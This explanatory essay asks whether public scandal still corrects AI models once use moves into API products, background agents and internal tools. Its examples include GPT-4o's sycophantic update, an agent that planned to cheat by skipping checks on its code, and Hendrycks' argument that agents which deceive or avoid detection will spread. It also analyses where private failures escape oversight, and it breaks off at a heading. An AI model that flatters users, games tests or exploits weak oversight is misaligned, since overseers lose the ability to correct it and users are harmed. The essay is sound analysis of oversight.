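# Does Public Scandal Lose Its Power to Correct AI Models as AI Moves into Private Business Use?

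## What is scandal-based selection, and how does it change AI models?

Scandal-based selection is the process by which public exposure of an AI model's misbehavior makes the model, or the trait behind the misbehavior, less likely to persist in later models. In a familiar case, a chatbot gives answers that people find absurd or dangerous, users post screenshots, journalists ask questions, and the developer withdraws or retrains the model. This process doesn't require a regulator to act, but it does require an audience that can see the failure. With a public chatbot, almost anyone can see it, often by typing the same question and getting much the same answer.

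Developers also supply models for work without such an audience. Companies build them into their own software, leave them running on long tasks, or give them to employees behind a login. Whether public embarrassment can still correct models in these settings depends on which steps of the process need the public.

### Selection without genes

The term "selection" comes from evolutionary biology, but the process can also occur outside living things. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions: members of a population vary, later members resemble the earlier ones they derive from, and some variants spread more than others. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI development meets all three.

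Rival companies' models vary, and a single company may test several candidate versions before it releases one. Inheritance is looser than in animals. A developer may train an old model further or start from scratch, but Hendrycks points out that even a new model reuses architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before, which makes it similar enough to earlier models to count as inheritance. Differential survival means that people keep, copy or imitate some models and drop others.

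After a scandal, a developer can retrain the model, or leave it alone and change the product built around it, for instance by adding a filter. In the extreme case, the company that sells the product goes out of business. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, cite the airline Pan Am, whose security failures came to light after the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 and led to legal settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. But software companies can usually remove the offending trait and stay in business.

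Boudry and Friederich also note that companies borrow from one another's products, so a product can inherit features from several developers. Competitors may therefore adopt a correction that one developer made under public pressure, even if they had no scandal of their own. They may also copy a fault that helps a product sell.

### The six links

For a scandal to change later models, six things have to happen in order:

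1. A failure happens: the model does something that people would object to if they knew of it.
2. Someone outside the developer sees the failure and can show it to others.
3. Observers recognize that an AI system caused it, and which one. This step is called attribution.
4. The developer pays a price, in customers, reputation, money or an abandoned release.
5. The developer changes something: the model, its instructions or the tests it must pass.
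6. The change carries into later models.

The chance of exposure is the probability that the public learns of a failure and ties it to the AI system that caused it. Whether exposure hurts the developer, whether the developer then changes the model, and whether later models keep the change depend more on the developer's incentives and methods. Developers also find and fix many faults that no outsider notices, through ordinary quality control. In any real case, it is hard to tell how much of a correction came from quality control and how much from the public.

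### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the spring of 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which then had about 500 million weekly users. On April 24, OpenAI began to roll out an update that made the model markedly more sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval. Most of the evidence on what followed comes from two OpenAI statements, the short *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* from the end of April and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) from May 2.

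The failure began in training. After a model has learned from a large body of text, OpenAI tunes it by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and training makes the higher-rated kind more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

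OpenAI's checks before launch did not stop the sycophantic update. It did well on the standard test sets, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers had reported that the behavior "felt" slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI relied on the good results, which it later called the wrong decision. The episode matters for private deployment because the users' private feedback failed to reveal the fault and counted in favor of release.

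People saw the fault within days of the update reaching everyone. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described widespread reports that the chatbot supported even delusions and destructive ideas, along with criticism from AI experts and former executives. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called it a big story and said several journalists had already contacted him about it. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance and admitted that it said too little about the changes in its release notes, but users could easily tell that the company was responsible because the product carried its name and had behaved differently the week before.

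The harm to the company is the worst-documented step in this process. Neither of OpenAI's statements mentions lost subscribers or revenue. The visible harm was that OpenAI abandoned an update, spent some days on urgent engineering and suffered a good deal of embarrassment. Willison thought the first statement had little substance and that the most notable thing about it was that OpenAI had published it at all.

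By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when metrics such as A/B results look good.

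It is unclear from OpenAI's two statements how much the scandal contributed to the reversal. OpenAI wrote that it had spent the weekend monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, so its own data might have led to the same decision without any outcry. There is some reason to doubt this, because similar data, though from far fewer users, had favored the update a few days earlier, and OpenAI's April statement thanked everyone who had spoken up. Public complaint probably affected at least how quickly OpenAI reversed the update and how much it explained the decision.

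OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the testing document released with GPT-5 in August 2025, lists gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o and claims significant advances in reducing sycophancy. According to the card's figures, reproduced in the commentary *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the sycophancy score on a fixed set of test conversations fell from 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main. In preliminary measurements on real traffic, sycophantic responses became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. OpenAI made these measurements itself, but it used a recent GPT-4o as the baseline rather than the withdrawn update, so the improvement went further than undoing one bad release.

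OpenAI's tests changed too. In May, the company said its research on users' emotional reliance was not yet part of its deployment process. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which covers a version launched that October, lists emotional reliance among its new evaluation sets. Such a test may be the more durable form of inheritance, because it can catch the same fault in a later model that shares little with the original.

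Two doubts remain about how well the correction worked. The commentary *GPT-5s Are Alive* warns that training against sycophancy people notice may produce sycophancy they do not notice. Some users also wanted the old behavior back. *Adam Newgas's Shortform* recalls many complaints after GPT-5's launch asking OpenAI to reinstate the earlier model, though a brief forum post is weak evidence. If that recollection is right, market demand worked against the pressure from the scandal.

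### Wild selection or domestication?

Hendrycks expected market pressure to prevail in such contests. He argued that competition pushes companies and militaries to give AI agents more work with less supervision, and that oversight shrinks as months pass without a need for correction. Under these conditions, the agents that get results spread, including those that get them by deception or by gathering power. He calls such agents "selfish", meaning that their behavior helps them spread at others' expense, whether or not they have any intentions. For example, he compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, which gives it an advantage when breaking the law would help it, but only where detection is unlikely.

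Hendrycks also named sycophancy as a likely product of training, because people who try to reward a model for being right actually reward it for saying what they believe is right. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings to train GPT-4o closely fits that description, although OpenAI reversed the result within days. The economist Tyler Cowen had raised two objections to Hendrycks in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023). He wrote that people will reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, and that Hendrycks offered no formal model of those choices. The objection is partly fair, but the fault in GPT-4o was that it was trained to please people.

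In a fuller reply, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but argue that little follows from this, because the conditions hold equally for wild wolves and bred dogs. Breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and they kill aggressive animals or keep them from breeding. People likewise decide which AI systems to develop, approve and release, so domestication is the better comparison. A system that showed signs of deceit would, other things being equal, leave fewer successors. Competition need not undermine this selection. Airlines, for example, compete partly on their safety records, and flying has become much safer. Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated systems are not necessarily safe, since breeders have also produced fighting dogs and armies may want lethal machines.

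Boudry's 2026 essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* applies the idea to current models. He argues that deceptive behavior lowers a model's prospects because labs invariably respond by retraining against it. In these terms, scandal-based selection is one way people domesticate AI.

The argument depends heavily on what the breeder can observe. *The Selfish Machine?* quotes Darwin's remark that man "can act only on external and visible characters." An air crash is highly visible, and investigators know whose aircraft it was. Dog breeders live with their dogs, so they can see which ones bite. If they had sold every puppy to distant owners and heard nothing more, they could not have bred out biting.

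Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published a paper in April 2026 on AI systems that could evolve. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they warn that any imperfect attempt to control the reproduction of such systems will select most strongly for traits that escape control. Their later *Reply to Boudry* (2026) objects that evaluation of complex systems will inevitably be "phenotypic", meaning that people will judge surface behavior because they cannot understand the workings underneath. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes that this is probably true and carries some risk, but answers that breeders worked this way for millennia without knowing anything about genetics.

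That answer holds only if the selectors see a model's outward behavior. The dispute concerns what goes on inside a model, which is hard to read wherever the model runs, but private deployment hides the behavior too. A bad habit that appears only in unobserved work meets no public pressure, even if the model isn't deceptive. Boudry and Friederich doubt that deceptiveness could build up over many generations of AI without provoking an effective response from the designers. Their doubt is reasonable where designers learn what their systems do, and weaker where nobody tells them. Besides the public, business customers, regulators and the developers' own testers also choose among models, and each group sees a different part of what the models do.

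### Four settings

How much outsiders can see depends on where a model is used. The table lists four settings. The provider develops and supplies the AI system, and the deployer uses it. These are often different organizations in two of the settings, and nearly always in a third.

| Setting | How people use the model | Who can see a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Public chat | Anyone converses with the developer's own chatbot | Any user, who can usually repeat it and knows whose model it is |
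| API products | Another company's software calls the model through an application programming interface (API) and presents the result as its own | That company and its customers, who may not know which model produced it |
| Background agents | An AI agent carries out a task over many steps with tools, such as running code or sending messages, while nobody follows each step | Whoever checks the result or reads the logs |
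| Internal tools | Employees use the model inside their organization | Staff, often under a duty of confidentiality |

These categories overlap, since an agent can run inside an internal tool or behind an API product. "Private deployment" covers any use in which the general public can neither observe the system's behavior nor reproduce it. Most internal tools and background agents qualify. API products fall in between. A shopper may see a chatbot's bad answer on a retailer's website but be unable to tell which developer's model wrote it. Even a familiar model name can mislead people. Simon Willison noted in a second post (Willison (2025)) that ChatGPT ran its own custom version of GPT-4o, so a fault the public found in the chatbot was not necessarily present in the GPT-4o that other companies used through the API.

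Internal deployment is a special case of the internal tool in which the company that developed a model uses it in-house, often before releasing it or without ever releasing it. That company is then both provider and deployer. If the model fails, the developer's own employees are the first to know, and outsiders may have no released version to test for the same fault.

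## How much AI use takes place outside public chat?

Public chat is probably still how most people use AI. But at least one leading developer, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and sells mainly to businesses, now earns most of its revenue elsewhere. The evidence on how much text models process, and on actions with consequences, also points to use outside public chat, though less firmly. Most of the detailed figures come from Anthropic, so they are better evidence of the direction of change than of the amount of private use across the industry.

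### Users and revenue

The market research firm Emarketer forecasts that 36.6% of US internet users will use ChatGPT in 2026, 27.4% will use Google's Gemini and 5.4% will use Claude, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* (2026). These figures count someone who asks for one recipe a month the same as a programmer who runs agents all day. They probably also miss people who use a model only through another company's software.

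Despite its small share of users, Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to the prospectus it filed in October 2026 before its IPO (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, 2026). More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months, and the five largest supplied about a quarter of revenue. Most of the money comes from businesses that pay for the models by usage (Daily Sabah, *Anthropic's IPO*, 2026). Before the prospectus appeared, an analyst quoted in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* put the business share at roughly 80%.

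That 80% is only a rough guide to private deployment, because businesses also pay for customer-service chatbots that anyone can talk to, and individual subscribers can run agents at home.

Anthropic's regular usage reports cover only the API traffic that reaches it directly, so they leave out use of Claude bought through customers' existing accounts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026), the prospectus shows that these sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

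### Tokens

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and customers billed by use pay per token. Measuring AI use in tokens gives long tasks more weight. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) compared work-related conversations by what they produced. Building an app took more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and a typical explanation took about a fifth as many, so one app used about as many tokens as fifteen explanations. The comparison covers chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, but not Claude Code, its coding agent. In a separate analysis, Anthropic found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

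The June report doesn't divide total tokens between chat and the other products, so it doesn't give the private share directly. It does report that most use of Claude a year earlier was conversation between a person and an assistant, and that sessions now increasingly consist of long tasks that an agent carries out.

Programming has led this move. In the March edition of the same series, Anthropic (2026) found that between August 2025 and February 2026 the share of computing and mathematical tasks rose by 14% in API traffic and fell by 18% on Claude.ai, the company's public chat site. Claude Code accounts for much of the coding in the API sample. It splits a job into many small calls, and Anthropic's method labels each call as a separate task, so the traffic can grow faster than the number of jobs.

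People sometimes keep watching a model's work when its use moves to the API. API customers are far more likely than chat users to give an instruction and let the model carry it out, but the automated share of API traffic fell sharply in the March data. One plausible reason is that Claude Code, which often has a programmer at the keyboard, made up more of the sample.

Public chat has kept growing even as private use gains share. Anthropic reported that sign-ups rose from about February 2026 and brought in more casual users, who asked about sports results, product comparisons and home maintenance. Personal use rose from 35% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 to 42% in February. Programming and related tasks still made up 35%, so chat has not lost its technical users. But as everyday questions take up a larger share of chat, the faults people find there may reveal less about how the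 same models behave on long technical jobs.

### Actions with consequences

A chatbot's bad answer usually does harm only when somebody acts on it, but an agent can do harm directly, for example by breaking into a website (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, *The 2025 AI Agent Index*). A count of actions will therefore be higher for agents almost by definition, so it is more useful to ask how many of those actions matter.

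The best available answer comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls (single requests by a model to use a tool) from the public API. Claude classified each call and rated its risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field for more than a few percent. About 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73% seemed to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

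These numbers are fairly reassuring, but less so for highly complex tasks, where people were involved in 67% of calls, compared with 87% for the simplest tasks. Even 0.8% of this sample is about 8,000 actions, and the sample is only part of the traffic. A reversible action can also do damage if nobody notices that it needs reversing. One higher-risk group in the study was agents installing fixes on live web applications, where a bad fix can affect customers until someone removes it.

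Anthropic could see only part of what its customers' agents were doing. It could not reliably link separate API calls into one session, and it could not tell whether a financial trade was real or simulated. The researchers suspected that many apparent data thefts were tests, and they may have missed human checks made later in a customer's own system, so their estimates could be too high or too low. Because they sampled individual calls, long coding jobs count for more than short tasks in other fields.

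Anthropic has a fuller view of Claude Code because it runs the product and can follow whole sessions. The median stretch of work before the agent stopped was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th-percentile stretch grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. New users let the agent act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Much of this work is hidden from outsiders, but a person is often present while it happens.

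Evidence on how many organizations use agents is weaker. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies from June and July 2025, in which 62% of respondents said their organizations were at least experimenting with agents. That figure is more than a year old and includes trials, so it doesn't measure how many companies now rely on agents for daily work. The trend is clearer in software. Anthropic reports that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, has more than doubled since late 2025.

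### Use inside the developers

User counts and revenue don't measure how much AI companies use their own models, because in-house use adds no customers or sales. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue that this hidden use will involve the most capable systems.

Stix and colleagues argue that a growing number of AI systems will probably serve only their developers, possibly for as long as the systems are in use. They reason that AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers, so a system that can do their work is especially valuable to the company itself. The first company to automate its research could build a better system sooner, use that system to speed up research again, and pull further ahead of its rivals. It might also release less to the public, to keep competitors from learning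 what it has.

The claim that developers use the best systems first is hard to dispute, since a company has a new model before its customers do. The important questions are how long the company keeps the model to itself and what it uses the model for. The claim that some advanced systems will never be released is a forecast, and the developers' finances give some reason to doubt it. Hindustan Times reported from the prospectus that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the computing capacity. A company with commitments of that size has a strong motive to sell access to its best models.

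The same prospectus also supports the other side. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", which means using AI to improve AI. By his account, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. That is close to the incentive Stix and colleagues described. A company could satisfy both motives by selling one model while its researchers work with a stronger one.

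Stix and colleagues acknowledge a significant information gap about internal AI use. One of their few examples is that Google had used AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code by 2024. By Anthropic's own measurements, Claude Code's success rate on its staff's most challenging tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. These figures don't measure how much of Anthropic's work the agent was doing.

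### Chat is private too

A conversation with a chatbot is normally as private as an employee's session with an internal tool. The GPT-4o fault became public because users posted their own chats and others could check the same product. One screenshot might be a fake or a fluke, but a fault that thousands of strangers can reproduce is much harder to dismiss. Strangers cannot run the same check on an agent that works on a company's own files under that company's instructions.

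People who delegate more also see less of the work as it happens. Anthropic found that when users produced blog posts and articles, the median conversation in chat and Cowork took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt, even though the requests were similar. The Claude Code users might still check the finished article carefully, but they had fewer chances to notice a problem along the way. Across all types of output, Anthropic rated Claude's autonomy 0.37 points higher on a five-point scale in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. About two-thirds of that gap came from people handing over more of the same tasks, and the rest came from a different mix of work.

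Chat users also delegate tasks. In November 2025, Anthropic classified 45% of Claude.ai conversations as automated, meaning that the user handed over a task with little further input. These users may miss an error, but someone else using the same public chatbot can still find the same fault.

### What developers publish about their agents

Published test results could partly make up for this loss of outside checking. Staufer and colleagues documented 30 widely used or prominent agents as of the end of 2025, and looked for published test results for each. The agents were 12 chat products, 5 agents that operate a browser or device, and 13 platforms for business tasks. The researchers searched public documents, tried demonstrations where they could, and gave the developers four weeks to correct what they had recorded. They did not test the agents' behavior.

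The researchers tried to fill in 45 fields of information for each agent, eight of them about safety. They found nothing public for 135 of the 240 safety fields, or 56%, compared with 17% of fields overall. Safety information was missing most often for business platforms, at 66% of fields, followed by browser agents at 60% and chat products at 44%. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and for 23 agents the researchers found no information on third-party testing. Only four agents had a system card that covered the agent itself and not just the underlying model. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields.

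The empty fields are stronger evidence of how little an outsider can learn than of developers skipping tests. Business platforms tend to treat safety as a matter of data security and compliance, and they may show customers documents that the public never sees. One of the eight fields lists known incidents, and a blank there may mean that nobody has reported any. Most of the 30 agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose developers publish much more about safety, but tests of a model alone may miss faults that appear once it has tools and permission to act.

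Staufer and colleagues included only publicly available products, which left out tools that companies build for their own use. Their figures therefore cover the more visible part of the market. Even among these products, the ones for business came with the least safety information.

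## Where do private failures drop out of sight?

Some private failures go unnoticed, and others are mistaken for human error or ordinary software bugs. But probably the largest share drop out of sight after they are recognized, because the people who know about them often have little reason to tell the public and are occasionally not allowed to.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six filters that a failure must pass to enter a public database of AI incidents:

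1. Detection: the harm occurs and someone can notice it.
2. Attribution: someone recognizes it as an AI failure.
3. Recording: a record comes into being and survives.
4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
6. Scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

A scandal requires only the first four, as long as observers also identify the AI system responsible. The last two affect whether researchers can count the failure afterwards.

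### Detection

In public chat, the person who asks a question usually reads the answer at once. They may miss a subtle error, but a common fault will reach many thousands of readers, some of whom know the subject. Customers of a product built on an API also read its output, but they know less about how it should behave. If a retailer's chatbot wrongly refuses a refund, a shopper may assume the refusal is store policy.

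People often read only the result of a background agent's work, which can look fine. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a coding assistant that adds subscription payments to a web application but leaves out the code that bills customers again each period. The first payments would go through, so the company might not notice the problem until the second month's payments failed to arrive.

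Internal tools have few users, though those users may be better at spotting errors than the public. An accountant, for example, is more likely than a random chat user to catch a wrong tax rule. But a rare fault has few chances to appear in an office with twenty accountants, and separate offices that each see it once have no easy way to find out that they share a problem.

### Attribution

Unlike users of a public chatbot, users of a product built on an API often don't know whose model they are using. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow business customers to build Claude into their own products and require them to warn users that factual claims in the output may be false. Users may infer from such a warning that AI is involved, but they can't learn from it alone whose model wrote the answer.

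Even people who know which model was involved may misjudge what went wrong. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-service agent that looks up each shopper's order history before giving advice. When the order system limits requests, the agent can't get the history and gives generic advice instead. A shopper would probably blame the AI, although the problem lies in the connection to the order system. A company can also make the opposite mistake and blame a bug in its own software for a model's error. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that when several companies' agents interact, failures can arise that no single organization's controls can reach.

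An agent's failure is much harder to reproduce than a public chatbot's, which strangers can repeat themselves. Investigators may need the same model version and settings, the tools the agent used, and the code connecting them. Outsiders rarely have any of this for a background agent or an internal tool.

Staff inside a company usually know which AI tool they used, but one of them may still be blamed if it fails. Anthropic's terms make it the "Customer's responsibility to evaluate whether Outputs are appropriate for Customer's use case" and to judge where a person should review them. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which applied until the end of 2025, made the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs". Its later Services Agreement also makes customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, including what users of their own applications do.

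These clauses divide responsibility between companies and don't assign it to individual employees. But once a company has accepted the duty to check the output, it can easily blame whoever did the checking. If an analyst sends a client a report containing a figure the model made up, the manager may attribute the error to the analyst's carelessness. It is unclear how often this happens.

### Recording

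Background agents often leave better records than chat does. A chat user has the conversation and perhaps a screenshot. Ezell and colleagues write that an agent's full log includes its prompts, the outside information it received, its reasoning trace (the text a model writes while working through a task), and its timestamped actions. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company stores transcripts of sessions on users' own machines, in products such as Claude Code, for six years unless the customer has arranged otherwise.

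But the provider doesn't always hold these records. Some business customers have zero-data-retention contracts, under which Anthropic does not store prompts or responses "at rest after the API response is returned". It makes exceptions when the law requires storage or when its automated safety systems flag something, in which case it may keep the material for up to two years. When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the cloud company handles their data. When an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen, the screenshots stay with the customer.

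Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that zero retention may rule out a fuller investigation of an incident. Customers can still keep their own logs, but the provider can't search them for a fault that many customers share.

In 2026, Anthropic and its business customers disagreed over how much customer data the company should see. In June, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its most capable models. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, it did so because some attacks become visible only across many requests, as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt hoping that one will get past the safeguards.

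In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a different approach, called Private Safety Processing. Until then, OpenAI's safety systems for zero-retention customers had examined each interaction separately. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the new system looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal. OpenAI requires customers who use it to set up storage that they control.

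Anthropic partly relaxed its data retention requirement about two weeks later. Its *Covered Models* still gives 30 days as the default, so the headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change. Eligible customers may use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal business applications until Anthropic offers monitoring that can keep the data in customer-controlled cloud storage. The exemption therefore covers the uses that outsiders already see least.

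Longer retention would be of limited help in finding ordinary faults, because both companies designed these systems mainly to catch people who misuse a model. A model that miscalculates invoices breaks no usage rule, so a search for misuse would probably miss it. Retained data may also go unread. By default, Anthropic bars its staff from reading the conversations it retains under this policy. A small group of approved reviewers can see them only through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag.

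### Disclosure

Someone who gets a bad answer from a chat assistant or a retailer's chatbot can post it in a minute, usually at little risk. But the record of an AI agent's failure inside a company may contain the company's files, instructions and customer data. An employee who published it could lose their job, and the company would draw attention to its own mistake by publishing it.

The provider may know about the failure too, but its contract with the customer limits what it can reveal. Anthropic's terms treat everything the customer puts in and everything the model returns as the customer's confidential information. Anthropic may share it only with employees, agents and advisers who need to know. If a court orders disclosure, Anthropic must normally notify the customer and cooperate fully with the customer's efforts to prevent or narrow it. OpenAI's earlier terms also treated customer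 content as confidential.

None of these clauses prevents the customer from going public, since the customer owns the output. The terms that Anthropic (2024) set for customers who used Claude through Google's Vertex service were stricter, and neither side could make public statements about the customer's use without the other's permission. The publicity clause in Anthropic's current standard terms has no such rule. xAI, which makes the Grok models, supplies test versions of its products on a confidential basis, so a business that finds a fault in one may not be free to describe it. Anthropic requires US government agencies to warn it before they release its confidential information under freedom-of-information law, which gives the company time to seek an exemption.

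Disputes can also stay private. A customer that can't settle a complaint with Anthropic informally must generally take it to binding arbitration, which normally has no public hearing.

Contracts therefore explain the provider's silence better than the customer's. Most customers could describe their own failures, but they probably keep quiet because they would gain little and might lose business. Developers have similar motives. Ezell and colleagues write that developers have poor incentives to share some of what they learn from incidents.

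### An example with invented numbers

Small losses at each filter compound. The figures below are invented, and each gives the share of failures reaching a filter that pass it.

| Filter | Public chat | Background agent |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Attribution | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Recording | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Disclosure | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Chance of exposure | 0.19 | 0.01 |

Out of 1,000 failures of each kind, the public would learn of about 194 chat failures and 10 agent failures. Disclosure contributes most to this nineteenfold gap, because chat failures are six times as likely to pass that filter, but no single filter explains the whole gap. If people noticed and correctly attributed every agent failure, the chance of the public learning about each one would still be only 0.04. Raising the agent's disclosure rate alone to the chat level would instead bring that chance to 0.06.

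An API product would probably fall between the two columns. An internal tool might do better than the agent on detection if skilled staff read its output, but no better on disclosure.

### When private failures are easier to expose

These averages can mislead, because some private failures are much easier to expose than a bad chat answer. The agent's log may help investigators trace a failure to its cause, as well as record that it happened. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI test in which an agent's reasoning trace contained a plan to cheat by skipping checks on its code. An investigator with that trace knows more than someone who has only the finished program. Traces don't always reflect how a model reached its result, but the record of its actions is still useful when they don't.

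An agent's mistakes can also be too large to miss. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent that changed the settings on a user's computer until the machine no longer worked. Physical harm attracts even more attention. Mengesha and colleagues put a fatal autonomous vehicle crash among the incidents most likely to enter a database, partly because a regulator investigates it.

A business that suffers the damage may have security staff who can trace it, lawyers who can demand records and an insurer that wants an explanation. Few chat users have any of these. If another company ran the agent, the victim also has no contract with that company requiring it to keep quiet.

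Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a destructive agent failure passes the four filters with probabilities of 0.95, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.4. Its chance of exposure would be about 0.29, higher than for the average chat failure in the table. Disasters can therefore still come to light under private deployment, which is more likely to hide small, repeated errors. Such errors may make up most failures, since only 0.8% of actions in Anthropic's sample of tool calls appeared irreversible. Better logs and forensic work don't guarantee disclosure, because investigators report to whoever hired them.

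### What the incident databases leave out

Failures that become public still have to pass the last two filters before researchers can count them. The two best-known collections are the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization. The database had 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues wrote, and the monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, or events that could plausibly have led to harm.

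Volunteers submit reports to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide which to include. 123 named contributors supplied 84% of the submissions. Most of those who described their methods find incidents by reading the news, though some also run searches. The OECD monitor takes groups of articles from a news service and uses language models to sort them. Both therefore depend heavily on journalists, and they are more likely to record sudden, dramatic harm to people who can complain in English.

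Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a US chatbot whose shocking output goes viral as an incident with a high chance of inclusion. Their example with a low chance is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalizes people in certain postcodes. The lender eventually replaces the model, but no one ever identifies the pattern. A background agent or an internal tool can easily cause the same slow, scattered harm.

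Some private failures also fall outside the definitions that incident databases use. The AI Incident Database accepts reports of alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. The OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm, such as injury, a violation of rights or damage to property. If an agent tried to delete a company's records and someone stopped it, the event could count as a near miss in the AI Incident Database and a hazard under the OECD's definitions. An internal tool that wastes staff time with poor analysis might not qualify for either database, even if the same flaw could do serious damage elsewhere.

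The databases also count some events more than once. The OECD monitor processes articles in a rolling four-day window, so a story that returns to the news a month later can become a second incident. The monitor also picks up general articles about a type of harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

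### Why rising counts don't settle the question

The number of recorded AI incidents can rise even as failures become harder to see. That number is roughly the amount of use, multiplied by the rate of harm per use, multiplied by the share of harms that someone reports and a database records. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that companies use agents ten times as much, the agents cause harm at the same rate, and the recorded share falls by half. The count would still rise fivefold.

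Mengesha and colleagues tried to measure use and harm separately in their study of chatbots and self-harm. They estimated that US users had about 4 million conversations in 2024 in which they sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and about 12 million in 2025. By their estimate, the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of failures therefore rose by about two-thirds, while the failure rate fell from 60% to about a third.

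These figures are rough. The researchers assumed that what OpenAI had published about ChatGPT also held for other chatbots, and under their model, the probability that use was growing while harm per use fell was only 59%. Still, the estimates are far more informative than the raw counts. In the AI Incident Database, the number of harms that matched their question rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, almost entirely because of two entries that summarized a widespread problem.

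The same method would be harder to apply to private deployment. Mengesha and colleagues needed OpenAI's figures on how many users showed signs of suicidal intent and how often its models responded badly, and they note that usage data is missing or unpublished for most types of AI harm. They also rely on comparisons over time, arguing that a stable reporting bias cancels out. When work moves from public chat to agents and internal tools, that bias changes. Comparing incident counts before and after the move would mix a change in the amount of harm with a change in how many people could see it.

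## What does lower visibility do to selection?

Lower visibility weakens the selection against a bad trait, and if the chance of exposure falls far enough, the trait begins to spread. How far depends on how much the developer gains from the trait and how much it loses if the trait is exposed. No one has good measurements of either for real AI models, so the figures below are invented and are mainly useful for finding out which assumptions matter most.

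### The threshold

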